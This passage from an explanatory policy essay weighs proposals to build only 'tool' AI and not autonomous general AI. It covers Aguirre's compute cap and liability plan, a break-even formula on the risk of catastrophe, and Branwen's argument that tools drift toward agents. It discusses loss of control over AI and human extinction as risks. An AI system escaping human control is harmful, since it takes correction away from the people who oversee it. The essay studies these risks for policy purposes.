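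Even so, rules for DNA synthesis have a major advantage, because they apply however the customer designed the sequence. That matters more now that general models can run specialist ones. When Claude designed protein binders, it planned the work and specialist models proposed the shapes and sequences. A law covering only general models, or only biological tools, would apply to just some of the models involved.

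### The case for building only tools

Some campaigners cite the success of specialist systems to argue that humanity can have most of the benefits of AI without building systems that match or exceed people at everything.

The idea goes back at least to 2012, when Karnofsky contrasted "tool" AI with "agent" AI. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver but doesn't take the wheel. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, turned the idea into a detailed proposal in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

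1. The greatest danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, high generality and high autonomy, because people may be unable to control them.
2. Systems that lack at least one of these are much easier to control. AlphaFold, for instance, is extremely capable at its task but has little generality or autonomy.
3. Such tools can provide most of what people want from AI, including better medicine and faster science.
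4. Governments should therefore prevent companies from building the full combination, at least until someone can show how to control it.

To enforce this, Aguirre proposes limiting the computation used to train a model to 10²⁷ operations, and also limiting the computing speed available to run it. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, with lighter rules for narrow or passive systems.

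Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made a similar case in 2024. He defined tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. His examples of its benefits were AlphaFold's share of a Nobel Prize and the prospect of fewer road deaths. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement also says that AI tools could bring great gains in health and prosperity.

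### How much of the benefit do tools have to deliver?

The tool-AI argument seems to hold only if specialist systems are transformative, or close to it. Whether it requires this depends on how dangerous general AI would be.

Count the full benefit of general AI as 1. If companies build it, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that destroys the benefit and does further damage C. If they build only tools, people safely get a share f of the benefit. Tools are the better choice when

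f > 1 − p × (1 + C)

The required share changes very quickly with the assumptions:

| Probability of catastrophe | Share needed if the only loss is the benefit (C = 0) | Share needed if the further damage is nine times the benefit (C = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% |
| 5% | 95% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 0% |

Someone who puts the risk at 10% and the further damage at nine times the benefit should prefer tools even if they are nearly useless. If the same person put the risk at 1%, they should prefer tools only if tools would deliver almost all of the benefit. Experts are spread across this whole range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that some consider a loss of control over AI implausible, while others think it could lead to human extinction. The record of specialist systems matters most to people who believe the risk is real but small.

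The record so far is discouraging, because AlphaFold has had no detectable effect on early drug testing and the remaining bottlenecks are mostly work that doesn't suit specialist systems.

Supporters of tool AI have two good answers. First, the record comes from a period in which investors put most of their money into general models, and a restriction on general AI would presumably shift more of it to specialist models. Second, tool AI is a broader category than specialist AI. Aguirre's proposal allows a system that is intelligent and general as long as it has little autonomy, such as a chatbot that answers questions but doesn't act. Such a chatbot could help a scientist choose experiments and combine the results of several specialist models. The benefits of tool AI could therefore be much larger than those of AlphaFold and similar systems, but then the case for tool AI depends on general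 models, and AlphaFold can't be the main evidence for it.

### Would tools stay tools?

The writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known objection in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. If a tool only makes recommendations, a person has to spend time reading each one and acting on it. A company that lets the system act for itself saves that time and can undercut its competitors. Branwen adds that systems often become more capable by acting, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run.

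Recent experience supports much of this objection. Claude could manage protein-design projects because its developers let it run software, look at the results and decide what to try next. A laboratory that used only passive tools would need people to do all of that. Companies will therefore be tempted to build agents, but governments may still be able to stop them. Aguirre proposes a legal limit because he doesn't expect companies to hold back voluntarily.

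The cap itself is harder to defend. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is half of Aguirre's cap, and at the recent growth rate of five times a year, the largest runs would pass it about five months later. A government adopting the cap now would probably have to deal with models that already exceed it. Compute is also a poor measure of whether something is a tool. An enormous weather model could exceed the cap while a small, autonomous general model stayed under it, and better training methods steadily increase what developers can do with a given amount of compute.

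Narrowness doesn't guarantee safety either. A swarm of armed drones could be dangerous even if it does only one thing, and a biological model could help design a pathogen without having goals. The formula above sets the risk of catastrophe from tools to zero. If the risk is higher, tools have to deliver more of the benefit to be worth choosing. A government that restricted general AI would also still need separate rules for the most dangerous specialist systems.

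If general models take methods from specialist systems, public funding for specialist systems will also speed up general AI to some extent. Reinforcement learning, for example, moved from video games to chatbots. A government that wanted the benefits of specialist systems without this side effect would do better to fund things that are useful mainly in one field, such as protein measurements or weather stations, than new training methods that anyone can reuse.
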